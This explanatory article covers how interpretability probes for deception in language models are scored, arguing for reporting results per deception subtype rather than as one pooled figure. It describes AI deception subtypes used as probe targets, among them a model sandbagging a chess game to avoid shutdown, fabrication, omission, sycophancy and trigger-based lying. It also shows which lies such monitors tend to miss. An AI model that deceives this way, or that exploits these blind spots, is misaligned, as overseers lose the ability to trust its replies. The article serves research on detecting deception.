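# Reporting interpretability probe results by concept subtype

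## What does a probe's headline score measure?

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and scores it for a concept. The concept may be simple, such as a part of speech, or relevant to safety, such as deception. Researchers test a deception probe on honest and deceptive replies and usually summarize the results in one number, the headline score. But deception has several subtypes. A model can invent a fact, leave one out, claim not to know something it knows, or deliberately do badly at a task. The headline score depends both on how well the probe does on each subtype and on how the researchers combine the results. Disaggregated reporting means giving the result for each subtype alongside the headline score or instead of it.

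### What a probe reads and how it learns

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe what happens at each layer as a sum:

new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update

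The attention module moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the vector at any depth is the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This sum is called the residual stream. The intermediate numbers a model computes are its activations, and most deception probes read them from the residual stream at one layer.

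A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector *h* by a weight and adds up the results. In the most common version, logistic regression, the probability of deception is σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *w* holds the weights, *b* is a constant and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training finds the *w* and *b* that best fit a set of labelled examples.

Many deception probes get those examples from instruction pairs. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. It starts with simple statements of fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth. Each statement is used as the model's reply under two different system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). One prompt reads "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about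 the world", and the other has "deceptive" in place of "honest". The researchers supply the reply word for word instead of having the model write it, so the two versions differ only in the prompt.

They then record the residual stream over the reply, drop the last five tokens, average the rest and fit a logistic regression that predicts which of the two prompts preceded the reply. Without those last tokens, a reply such as "The blue whale is the" is not yet true or false, so the probe has to rely on whatever the prompt has changed in the activations. To score a new reply, they average its activations in the same way and apply the same weights.

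No example in this training set is a lie that a model came up with, so testing on real lies always tests transfer. A probe's performance also depends heavily on the wording of the prompts. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B with different prompts, layers, facts and choices of token. The prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the layer for 2.7%. Two probes with the same name and architecture may therefore respond to different things. As Barez and colleagues point out, high accuracy means that one can decode a property from the activations, but the model may never use that property, and the probe may be detecting something correlated with it instead.

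### Four metrics

A probe gives each reply a number, and most uses need a threshold above which the reply counts as flagged.

Accuracy is the share of replies that the probe classifies correctly. It is misleading when one class is rare. If 10 of 100 replies are deceptive, a probe that flags nothing is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the deceptive replies that the probe flags and the honest replies that it does not flag. The same probe has a balanced accuracy of (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, which is what random guessing would score on average.

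AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. If three deceptive replies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two honest replies score 0.5 and 0.2, there are six possible pairs. The deceptive reply scores higher in every pair except 0.3 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the probe tends to rank honest replies above deceptive ones, which researchers call an inversion. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC rather than accuracy because a detector can rank replies well and still have low accuracy if its threshold is badly set.

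Anyone who runs a probe on live traffic needs a strict threshold, since most replies are honest and every false alarm takes up someone's time. Recall at a fixed false positive rate measures the share of deceptive replies the probe catches at such a threshold. With 1,000 honest replies and a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that only ten of them exceed. If 40 out of 100 deceptive replies also exceed it, recall is 40%.

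The last two metrics can give very different results. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on instruction pairs for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on a set of lies about hazardous knowledge. The probe had an AUROC of 0.936 but flagged none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flags 1% of the model's answers to ordinary instructions. Most of the lies scored above the honest replies in their own set, but all of them scored below that threshold. A recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which honest replies were used to set the threshold.

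Recall reported without a false positive rate is even less informative. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) used a default threshold of 0.5, and one of its logistic-regression probes caught 76% of the lies in a test set where the probe's AUROC was only 0.31. AUROC is the share of pairs of one lie and one honest reply in which the lie scores higher. Every lie above the threshold outscores every honest reply below it, so if a share *u* of the honest replies fell below the threshold, at least 0.76 × *u* of all pairs are in the right order. Only 0.31 of them are, so *u* is at most about 0.41, and the probe must have flagged at least 59% of the honest replies.

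### Falsehoods, lies and strategic deception

Someone has to label each reply as honest or deceptive before computing any of these figures. A falsehood is a statement that does not match the facts, whereas a lie depends on what the speaker believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement *S* that differs from the model's belief *B*, with the intent that the listener take *S* as true. If a model believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so, it utters a falsehood without lying. It lies if it knows the capital is Canberra but names Sydney to mislead a user.

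Whether language models have beliefs is debatable. For practical purposes, Ren and colleagues treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, and Al Zami and colleagues do much the same. Intent is harder to establish, and Ren and colleagues write it into their scenarios without checking for it separately.

Strategic deception is misleading someone as part of a plan. It overlaps with lying, but each can occur without the other. Hopkins and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 argument by Smith and colleagues, contrast it with reflexive deception, which is a response to a cue. Their example is the stick insect, which gives observers a false belief without planning anything. A model that changes its answer because the user sounded sure may be doing something similar. A model could also carry out a plan to mislead by saying only true things and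 leaving out the one that matters.

There is no agreed list of subtypes, and researchers draw the borders in different places. Moustafa and colleagues compare three kinds of lie, while Natarajan and colleagues take sixteen from a book of 1991, among them white lies, bluffs and forgeries. The following come up most often:

- Fabrication: a model backs up a claim with a study that does not exist.
- Omission: a model recommends a used car and leaves out that it failed its inspection.
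- Exaggeration: a model calls a modest rise in sales a record.
- Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance: Hopkins and colleagues told a model that too high a chess rating would lead to its shutdown, and it passed over a winning move that it chose without the threat.
- Denial of knowledge: a model says that it does not know an answer which it gives correctly in other circumstances.
- Sycophancy: a model drops its own answer to agree with the user's mistaken one.
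- Unfaithful reasoning: a model picks a wrong option because a star marks it, then defends the choice on other grounds and never mentions the star.

### Liars' Bench and MASK

Research on deception probes repeatedly uses two collections of test cases. One is Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025), which contains 72,863 lies and honest replies in seven datasets. Four open-weight models generated the replies: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Mistral Small 3.1 24B and Gemma 3 27B.

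In the convincing game, according to Moustafa and colleagues, the model is prompted to persuade the user of something about itself that contradicts its established belief, for instance about whether it is a human or an AI. For the gender-secret dataset, the benchmark's creators fine-tuned models (trained them further) to deny knowing the user's gender when they do know it.

The two harm-pressure sets use multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, framed with a harmful purpose such as building a bioweapon. In harm-pressure choice, the model has to pick an option, and according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the reply counts as a lie if the letter differs from the one the model gives under neutral conditions. In harm-pressure knowledge report, the model only has to say whether it knows the answer. A denial is a lie if the model had the answer in a neutral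 setting and honest if it did not, so identically worded denials can get different labels.

Of the other three sets, one concerns insider trading. In another, instructed deception, the system prompt orders the model to deceive or to be honest. The third, the soft-trigger set, comes from models that the creators fine-tuned to answer true-or-false questions wrongly whenever the prompt opens with a certain kind of phrase. *Telling FIBS* (2026) lists a male first name, an afternoon or evening time and a formal greeting as the triggers.

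Liars' Bench also includes its own probes, and later work compares new probes with them. The Mean Probe is trained on instruction pairs. The Follow-Up Probe adds the question "Was your last response deceptive?", fills in "No" as the answer, and reads the activations there. The Upper-Bound Probe is trained on the benchmark's lies, so its score serves as a ceiling.

Ren and colleagues built MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) to measure how often models lie, and probe builders reuse the models' replies as test data. The dataset contains 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each example pairs a prompt that gives the model a reason to make a false statement with neutral questions about the same fact. The label depends on whether the model's answers to the prompt and the neutral questions agree.

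*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises the six groups of examples in MASK: lies about well-known facts, lies about facts given privately in the prompt, doubling down on an earlier falsehood, made-up statistics, continuations of a draft that already contains falsehoods, and disinformation on request. All six involve explicit false statements. Ren and colleagues deliberately excluded omission, so a good result on MASK is no evidence that a probe can detect omission.

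### From several scores to one

Researchers can combine results from several subtypes or datasets into one score in two ways. They can compute a pooled score by calculating the metric once over all the examples, which weights every example equally and so gives the most common subtypes the most influence. Or they can compute an equal-weight mean by calculating the metric for each subtype and averaging the results, so that a subtype with 40 examples counts as much as one with 4,000.

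Neither figure has to be close to any of the scores behind it. On the five Liars' Bench datasets that Al Zami and colleagues use for the ordinary Llama model, the Mean Probe's AUROCs are 1.00, 0.95, 0.93, 0.41 and 0.12. The probe is close to perfect on three kinds of lie and worse than chance on the other two, but a reader who saw only the equal-weight mean, 0.682, would think it was a mediocre detector.

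A pooled score also depends on the subtype mix, which is the share of each subtype in the test set. The following table gives invented figures for a probe tested on 1,000 deceptive replies, with a threshold that flags 1% of honest replies.

| Subtype (invented figures) | Deceptive replies | Caught | Recall on the subtype | Headline score (pooled recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 900 | 810 | 90% | 82% |
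| Omission | 60 | 12 | 20% | 82% |
| Denial of knowledge | 40 | 2 | 5% | 82% |

The probe catches 824 of the 1,000 replies in the test set. Fabrications make up nine tenths of the test set and account for 810 of the replies caught. The equal-weight mean of the three subtype recalls is 38%.

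## How can one common subtype carry the overall score?

A pooled score gives common subtypes the most weight, but how much depends on which honest replies the test set contains. Some researchers compare every kind of deception with the same honest replies, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Others collect separate honest replies for each kind, and pooling these sets can raise or lower the score for reasons unrelated to detecting deception.

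### One set of honest replies

AUROC compares every deceptive reply with every honest one, so a test set with 1,000 deceptive replies and 500 honest ones gives 500,000 pairs. If 900 of the deceptive replies are fabrications, they take part in 450,000 pairs, or 90%, and that percentage stays the same however many honest replies there are. So if *w*ₖ is the share of subtype *k* among the deceptive replies and *A*ₖ is its AUROC against the honest replies:

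pooled AUROC = *w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + *w*₃*A*₃ + …

*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) proves this rule for groups of people instead of subtypes. It studies the scores that courts and lenders use to rank people by risk. The table below applies the rule to invented figures.

| Subtype (invented figures) | Deceptive replies | Share | AUROC | Share × AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
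| Fabrication | 900 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.882 |
| Omission | 60 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.033 |
| Sandbagging | 40 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.016 |
| All | 1,000 | 1.00 | | 0.931 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.931, but the equal-weight mean across the three subtypes is (0.98 + 0.55 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.64. The probe barely beats chance on omissions (0.55) and tends to score sandbagging below the negative examples (0.40). The pooled score is still high because fabrications (0.98) contribute 0.882 of it.

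Even a reader who knows the shares can learn almost nothing about the rare subtypes from the pooled figure. A probe with an AUROC of 0.99 on fabrications, 1 on sandbagging and 0 on omissions would also score 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.04 × 1 + 0.06 × 0 = 0.931. An AUROC of 0 means that every omission scores below every honest reply.

It can also lead a developer to choose the wrong probe. Suppose a second probe has AUROCs of 0.94, 0.80 and 0.80 on the three subtypes. Its pooled score is 0.846 + 0.048 + 0.032 = 0.926, slightly below the first probe's, although the second probe is far better at two of the three kinds of deception and only a little worse at the other. With these shares, a gain of 0.01 on fabrications raises the pooled score as much as a gain of 0.15 on omissions.

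Recall at a fixed threshold follows the same rule. For the probe in the previous section's table, the pooled recall is 0.90 × 90% + 0.06 × 20% + 0.04 × 5% = 82.4%. This works only if all the subtypes share one threshold. If researchers set a separate threshold for each, the pooled recall describes a detector that needs to be given a lie's subtype before it can flag the lie.

The overall false positive rate is also a weighted average, taken over the different kinds of honest reply. If sales chats make up 2% of honest replies, a probe can flag half of them and still have an overall false positive rate of 1%.

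Overall accuracy is the average of each group's accuracy, weighted by the group's share of all examples, honest and deceptive. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme case of a system that is 90% accurate because it is right about all 90 members of one group and wrong about all 10 members of another.

### Separate honest replies for each subtype

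Researchers often collect lies and honest replies from the same setting so that a probe cannot succeed by recognising the setting. Pooling the settings into one AUROC removes this protection, because the AUROC then also compares lies from one setting with honest replies from another.

Let *w*ᵢ be the share of the lies that come from setting *i*, and *v*ⱼ the share of the honest replies that come from setting *j*. Let *A*ᵢⱼ be the AUROC for lies from *i* against honest replies from *j*. Then:

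pooled AUROC = the sum, over every *i* and *j*, of *w*ᵢ × *v*ⱼ × *A*ᵢⱼ

This is the general form of Kallus and Zhou's result. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) derived the two-group version in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, while testing classifiers that flag toxic online comments. They wrote the AUROC of a merged dataset as an average of four AUROCs, each weighted by its share of the pairs.

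A probe can get a high pooled score without detecting lies. Suppose a test set contains two kinds of lies, exaggerations in sales chats and denials of knowledge in a quiz, along with honest replies from both settings. Suppose also that the probe responds only to sales talk, so it gives every reply in a sales chat a score of 1 and every quiz reply a score of 0. Within each setting all the scores are tied, and since a tie counts as half, both AUROCs are 0.5. But if 90% of the lies and only 10% of the honest replies come from sales chats, the pooled AUROC is 0.9.

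| Comparison (invented figures) | Share of pairs | AUROC | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales lies with honest sales replies | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| Sales lies with honest quiz replies | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 1 | 0.810 |
| Quiz lies with honest sales replies | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0 | 0.000 |
| Quiz lies with honest quiz replies | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| All | 1.00 | | 0.900 |

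The pooled AUROC is 0.90. If the honest replies had the same 90/10 split as the lies, it would be 0.405 + 0.09 + 0 + 0.005 = 0.50, which is the correct value for this probe. A smaller imbalance still inflates the score. *When, Not How Much* (2026), a paper on forecasting rare events, gives an example with two stretches of four time steps, one containing two positives and the other containing one. A score that is constant within each stretch, and higher in the stretch with more positives, has a pooled AUROC of 19/30, or 0.63.

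Something similar has happened with real probes. Several research groups have reported that a language model's activations early in its reasoning predict whether it will solve a maths problem. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, reconstructed one such result using 128 problems with 256 attempts at each. A probe that read the activations after four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. When Bulut tested the same probe within single problems, using the 22 that had enough successes and failures, the AUROC was 0.496. The probe could apparently tell easy problems from hard ones, but not successful attempts from failed attempts at the same problem. The two figures come from different subsets of the attempts, although the 22 problems contain 94% of all the failures.

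When there are many groups, comparisons within a group have little effect on the overall score. If seven settings contribute equally, only one pair in seven compares replies from the same setting. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), where the groups are questions, 99.05% of the pairs compare answers to different questions. One measure of a model's certainty had an AUROC of 0.583 for answers to the same question, 0.801 for answers to different questions, and 0.799 for all pairs together.

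Pooling can also make a good probe look mediocre. Suppose that honest replies score 0.6 and lies 0.8 in one setting, while honest replies score 0.1 and lies 0.3 in another, with equal numbers of all four. The probe ranks every lie above every honest reply within each setting. But the lies at 0.3 score below the honest replies at 0.6, so a quarter of the pooled lie-honest pairs are in the wrong order and the pooled AUROC is 0.75. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) gives a formula for cases like this, in which every group is half positive and the groups' scores do not overlap: pooled AUROC = ½ + ½ × (the sum of the squared group shares). For ten equal groups, that comes to ½ + ½ × 10 × 0.01 = 0.55, even though the ranking within each group is perfect.

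Such offsets occur in practice. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports that an early toxicity classifier had an AUROC of 0.98 among test comments containing the word "homosexual". Its AUROC was 0.43 for separating harmless comments containing the word from toxic comments in the rest of the test set. The classifier could separate toxic from harmless comments that used the word, but it scored all of them too high for a threshold that suited other comments. Al Zami and colleagues' probe had the opposite problem, scoring lies about hazardous knowledge too low for a threshold set on ordinary instructions.

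One common subtype can carry the overall score even when the scores within each group are good. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on data from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The model's AUROC was similar for Black defendants (0.737) and white defendants (0.701). But it ranked white defendants who reoffended violently above Black defendants who did not reoffend only 60.4% of the time, while it ranked Black defendants who reoffended violently above white defendants who did not reoffend 81.3% of the time.

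A detector that is better on every subtype can lose the pooled comparison. Movahhedrad and colleagues looked for such reversals among 35 methods of estimating whether a language model's answer is wrong, using saved outputs from four tasks. In the half of the data they kept for confirmation, 239 pairs of methods had one method that beat the other on all four tasks. For 66 of these pairs, pooling the tasks in some proportion reversed the order. When they adjusted each method's scores to have the same distribution in every task, all 66 reversals disappeared.

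Reversals are not necessarily common. The number of reversals in that study depended heavily on how the researchers marked answers as right or wrong. In a second experiment, on image classifiers, all 15 of the methods' wins across four families of image corruption held under every mix of those families.

Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing similar examples. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) reports AUROC within each programming problem alongside the pooled AUROC. The difference between the two is the part of the pooled score that comes from telling problems apart. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests probes for harmful requests by matching each harmful request with a harmless one and counting how often the harmful one scores higher. Neither measure shows whether a single threshold would work for all examples, because scores can be in the right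 order within every problem or pair while the two classes overlap overall.

### The mix in the training data

Training data also has a subtype mix, which affects what a probe learns. The effect is easiest to calculate for a difference-of-means probe. Researchers build one by subtracting the average activations of the honest training replies from those of the deceptive ones. This gives a direction in activation space, and a reply scores higher the further its activations lie along it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built by asking a model "Are you being deceptive?" and subtracting its activations for the answer "No" from those for "Yes".

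Let *d*ₖ be the direction that this subtraction gives for subtype *k* alone. If the subtypes have the same shares among the deceptive and the honest replies, or if there is one shared set of honest replies, then:

probe direction = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + …

Suppose two subtypes have directions of length 1 at right angles, and 90% of the deceptive replies in the training set belong to one subtype and 10% to the other. The probe direction is 0.9*d*₁ + 0.1*d*₂, and its length is √(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.906. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The probe's cosine with the common subtype is 0.9 / 0.906 = 0.99. Its cosine with the rare one is 0.1 / 0.906 = 0.11, so the probe barely detects the rare subtype even though the training set included examples of it.

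With a cosine of 0.11, the probe detects the rare subtype much less well than the headline score suggests. Suppose, again with invented figures, that activations are normally distributed with equal variance in every direction, and that each subtype's deceptive replies lie three standard deviations from the honest ones. For two normal distributions with the same spread, the AUROC is Φ(gap / √2), where the gap is in standard deviations and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. A probe trained only on the rare subtype would score Φ(3 / √2) = 0.98 on it. Along the 90/10 direction, the gap for the rare subtype shrinks to 3 × 0.11 = 0.33 and its AUROC falls to 0.59, while the AUROC for the common subtype stays at 0.98.

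If the developers retrained the probe on equal numbers of each subtype, both cosines would be 0.71 and both AUROCs 0.93. But on a test set with the original 90/10 mix, the unbalanced probe would have a pooled score of 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.94, against 0.93 for the balanced one. When training and test sets share the same skew, the pooled score can be higher for the probe that is worse at detecting the rare subtype.

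The effect of the mix depends on the cosine *c* between the subtypes' directions. If the directions are the same, the mix makes no difference. The average gap between the rare subtype's deceptive and honest replies, measured along the probe direction, is proportional to 0.1 + 0.9*c*. This gap is negative when *c* is below −0.11, so even slightly opposed directions can produce an inversion on the rarer subtype.

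If the settings make up different shares of the honest and deceptive replies, the probe direction gains another term, the sum of (*w*ₖ − *v*ₖ) × *m*ₖ, where *m*ₖ is the average activation of the honest replies in setting *k*. For the sales chats and the quiz, this term is 0.8 × (*m*_sales − *m*_quiz), which points from the quiz towards the sales chats. A training set with that imbalance could produce a probe that detects sales talk and scores 0.90.

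The effect of the subtype mix is harder to predict with logistic regression, the more common method. It minimises the total error over all the training examples, so a subtype with 90% of them has most of the influence at first. Once the probe separates those examples well, they contribute little error, and most of the remaining error comes from the rare subtype. If there are enough dimensions and regularisation (a penalty on large weights) is weak, the probe may fit both subtypes. Strong regularisation is likely to make the mix matter more.

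One large experiment suggests that training probes on more kinds of scenario does not always help. *Telling FIBS* trained 640 probes on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B with data from up to 28 scenario families, half honest and half deceptive, and tested them on 14 sabotage scenarios from the SHADE-Arena benchmark. With the number of training examples held fixed, adding more families helped little, but adding more examples improved every type of probe. Perhaps the directions for different families largely overlap. However, each family contributed the same number of examples, so the experiment did not test an uneven mix. It also tested the probes only on sabotage, which is one kind of deception.

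### Recomputing the score for a different mix

Anyone who has the AUROC for each subtype against a shared set of honest replies can calculate the pooled score for any other mix of subtypes. Suppose a company expects 30% of its model's deceptive replies to be fabrications, 50% omissions and 20% sandbagging. With the invented AUROCs of 0.98, 0.55 and 0.40, the pooled score is 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.649. The published 0.93 would be far too high for this company, which could not correct it without the separate scores.

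The pooled AUROC is a weighted average of the subtype scores, so no mix of these three subtypes can bring it below the lowest score, 0.40. The same applies to recall if the threshold stays the same. This lower bound is a rough estimate because it is based on only 40 sandbagging cases.

When each subtype has its own honest replies, working out the overall AUROC requires the AUROC for each subtype's lies against every subtype's honest replies, not just its own. That makes 9 figures for three subtypes and 49 for seven. If the subtype proportions can vary independently among the lies and among the honest replies, the lowest possible overall AUROC is the smallest of these figures. In the sales-and-quiz example, the smallest is 0, even though each setting scores 0.5 on its own.

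Borkan and colleagues proposed a shorter list, with three AUROCs for each group. The first compares the group's positives with its own negatives, the second its positives with everyone else's negatives, and the third its negatives with everyone else's positives. Since each figure involves the group directly, errors in a small group "cannot be drowned out by results from other groups". For a deception probe, a low AUROC for the group's lies against other groups' honest replies would suggest missed lies, and a low AUROC for its honest replies against other groups' lies would suggest false alarms. Testing every subtype against one large, shared set of honest replies is simpler, but it loses the protection of matched settings unless the researchers also report results for matched honest replies.

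Recomputing the score assumes that only the proportions of the subtypes change and that the replies within each subtype stay the same. A new model might omit facts in ways the test set didn't cover. A subtype can also contain a group of replies on which the probe does much worse than its average for that subtype.

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang et al., 2025) reports large differences of that kind in medical imaging. When chest X-rays were divided by recorded attributes such as age, sex and other illnesses, a classifier's accuracy varied within a fairly narrow range. When an algorithm divided the same images into 15 clusters, accuracy was around 90% in most of them but below 60% in some. The algorithm used the classifier's own predictions to form the clusters, which makes it easier to group mistakes together, so the method accounts for part of the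 gap. Still, a floor of 0.40 applies only to mixes of the subtypes as they were defined. If half of the sandbagging cases were of a kind that scores 0.10, a deployment with only that kind would score 0.10, well below the floor.

### Problems with the equal-weight mean

Giving every subtype the same weight keeps the most common one from dominating the overall score. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) uses an unweighted average over parts of its test data as its main result because a pooled AUROC can also rise when a method's scores happen to track the difficulty of each part. The average removes comparisons between examples from different parts, but it has other weaknesses.

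An average over subtypes can hide inversions, as it did for the Mean Probe in the previous section. AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.02 average 0.50, the same as random guessing, but someone who knows which subtype scores 0.02 can reverse the probe's output for that subtype and get 0.98, if they can tell when it is present. Otherwise, the probe does worse than guessing on that subtype. The published baseline probe of Natarajan and colleagues averages 0.689 over ten datasets, with individual scores from 0.374 to 0.984.

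The equal-weight mean also depends on how researchers define the subtypes. The three hypothetical AUROCs of 0.98, 0.55 and 0.40 have a mean of 0.64. If the researchers split fabrications into invented studies, invented quotations and invented statistics, and each scores 0.98, the mean becomes (3 × 0.98 + 0.55 + 0.40) / 5 = 0.78. If they instead merge the 60 omissions with the 40 sandbagging cases, the merged subtype scores 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.49 and the mean is (0.98 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.74. In both cases, each reply keeps its original probe score and the pooled AUROC is still 0.93.

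An equal-weight mean also implies a subtype mix, in which every category is equally common. That mix would be reasonable if someone had argued for it, but it usually just follows from the number of datasets available. A developer could raise the overall score by adding easy categories, perhaps without realising it.

### When a pooled score is the right figure

A developer choosing among hundreds of probes needs a way to rank them, and results broken down by subtype do not provide one by themselves. A pooled score can be the right one. If the test set has the same mix of subtypes as the traffic the probe will monitor, that mix is stable, and every missed lie does equal harm, then pooled recall at the working threshold is the share of lies the monitor can expect to catch. The probe with the highest pooled recall at an acceptable false positive rate is then the best choice for a developer who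 wants to miss as few lies as possible, even if another probe is better on rare subtypes.

Comparing scores across subtypes can also be legitimate. A company that sends the thousand highest-scoring replies to human reviewers is ranking sales chats against quiz answers, and a probe whose scores are badly offset between settings will fill the list with replies from one of them. Movahhedrad and colleagues therefore recommend a pooled AUROC when one score ranks examples from all the groups, and an average of the groups' AUROCs when people use the ranking only within each group. *When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?* (2026), which compares the two approaches on recordings of physical exercises, also concludes that neither is always right for deployment.

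If recall is available for each subtype, it is easy to account for some misses doing more harm than others. Suppose missing an omission does 20 times as much harm as missing a fabrication or a denial. The 1,000 deceptive replies in the previous section's table then represent 900 + 60 × 20 + 40 = 2,140 units of potential harm, of which the probe prevents 810 + 12 × 20 + 2 = 1,052. That is only 49% of the harm, even though the probe catches 82% of the lies.

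For deception, the hardest condition to meet is a known and stable mix of subtypes. Most test sets contain lies that researchers deliberately provoked, in proportions that reflect which kinds were easy to collect. Nobody has a reliable count of the lies models tell in ordinary use, partly because counting them would require a working lie detector, which is what these probes are meant to become.

Using a probe may also change the mix of subtypes. Suppose the company fixes the behaviour it finds with the probe, so that fabrications fall by 90%, omissions by 20% and denials by 5%, matching the probe's recall on each. Of the original 1,000 lies, 90 fabrications, 48 omissions and 38 denials remain. With the same recall on each subtype, the probe catches 81 + 9.6 + 1.9 = 92.5 of these 176 lies, so its overall recall falls from 82% to 53%.

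A developer who wants a single number can still report one by choosing the weights in advance and justifying them. Movahhedrad and colleagues ask the same of anyone who claims that a result holds over a range of mixes, since choosing a convenient range after seeing the scores changes the claim. If the developer reports the subtype results beside the weighted figure, readers who expect a different mix can apply their own weights.

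## How much do scores differ between types of deception?

Two studies from 2026 tested deception probes on several kinds of lie and reported each score separately. Natarajan and colleagues used ten test sets with Gemma 2 9B, and Moustafa and colleagues used four with Mistral Small 3.1 24B. In each study, the same probe did well on one kind of lie but tended to score honest examples as more deceptive than lies of another kind.

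### One baseline probe on ten test sets

Natarajan and colleagues used ten sets. Five come from MASK and cover all its groups except the made-up statistics. Three come from Liars' Bench: the convincing game, harm-pressure choice and instructed deception. The other two are 201 replies from tests on which the model may be sandbagging, and AI Liar, which has 54 replies from fictional scenarios that give the model a reason to lie. None of the ten consists of omissions.

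The baseline probe was trained on a general pair of honest and deceptive prompts. The table shows its AUROC on five of the ten datasets, alongside that of the best of sixteen more specialised probes. The row for the other five datasets is calculated from the published means.

| Test set | Baseline | Best specialised probe | Gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
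| MASK disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 | 0.059 | 7% |
| MASK doubling down | 0.565 | 0.727 | 0.162 | 29% |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 | 0.139 | 27% |
| MASK known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 | 0.323 | 86% |
| Other five sets (average) | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 11% |
| All ten (average) | 0.689 | 0.797 | 0.108 | 16% |

The baseline probe is almost perfect on the convincing game and barely better than guessing on sandbagging. On known facts, an honest reply outscores a lie in about 63% of pairs. A monitor built on this probe would work well on lies like those in the convincing game, but on lies like those in the known-facts set it would mostly flag honest replies.

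Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the convincing game is easy because its prompts explicitly tell the model to mislead the user. The baseline's training prompts do the same. In the known-facts set, the pressure to lie often comes from a role, such as company spokesperson, and the model has to infer that the role calls for a lie.

In one of these scenarios, which involves Boeing, truthfulness conflicts with loyalty. The model told the truth, but the baseline probe flagged its reply as deceptive. A probe trained on prompts about overt lies correctly scored the reply as honest. The researchers hypothesize that the baseline probe responds to honesty in a loose sense that includes doing what the role demands, so it gives a high deception score to a spokesperson who admits an awkward fact. If this happens often, it would explain the inversion, because the truthful replies in this set are the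 ones that break with the role.

However, the baseline also flagged a lot of harmless fiction, so the researchers infer that it may respond to making things up, whatever the purpose. That can't explain the Boeing reply, which was true. The probe may raise false alarms for more than one reason, and a few examples are not enough to tell which matters most.

Some of the errors may also come from wrong labels. MASK labels a reply by checking it against one chosen proposition. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that models often respond to these scenarios by lying about something else, which MASK does not count. Its researchers had a language model grade Gemma 3 27B's replies in the group where the prompt gives the facts, and the grader frequently found lies in replies that MASK had labelled honest.

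Mislabelled replies of this kind would make a good probe look worse. Suppose a probe has a true AUROC of 0.90, and 20% of the "honest" replies are really lies that score like the other lies. The measured AUROC is then 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. But errors like these only pull the score towards 0.5, so they could not produce 0.374 unless the mislabelled lies scored higher than the correctly labelled ones.

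### Sixteen specialised probes

To see whether specialised probes do better, Natarajan and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a pair of prompts for each of sixteen types of deception, then trained one probe on each pair in the same way as the baseline. The deceptive prompt for dishonesty under pressure is "Give the more favorable or convenient answer, even if it's not accurate," and the one for concealment is "Conceal how you know things or omit relevant context." The pressure probe did best on MASK known facts, and probes trained on prompts about concealment did best on sandbagging.

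They compared three ways of using these probes:

- The baseline has a mean AUROC of 0.689 over the ten sets.
- The single probe with the best average reaches 0.721.
- Picking the best specialised probe separately for each set gives 0.797.

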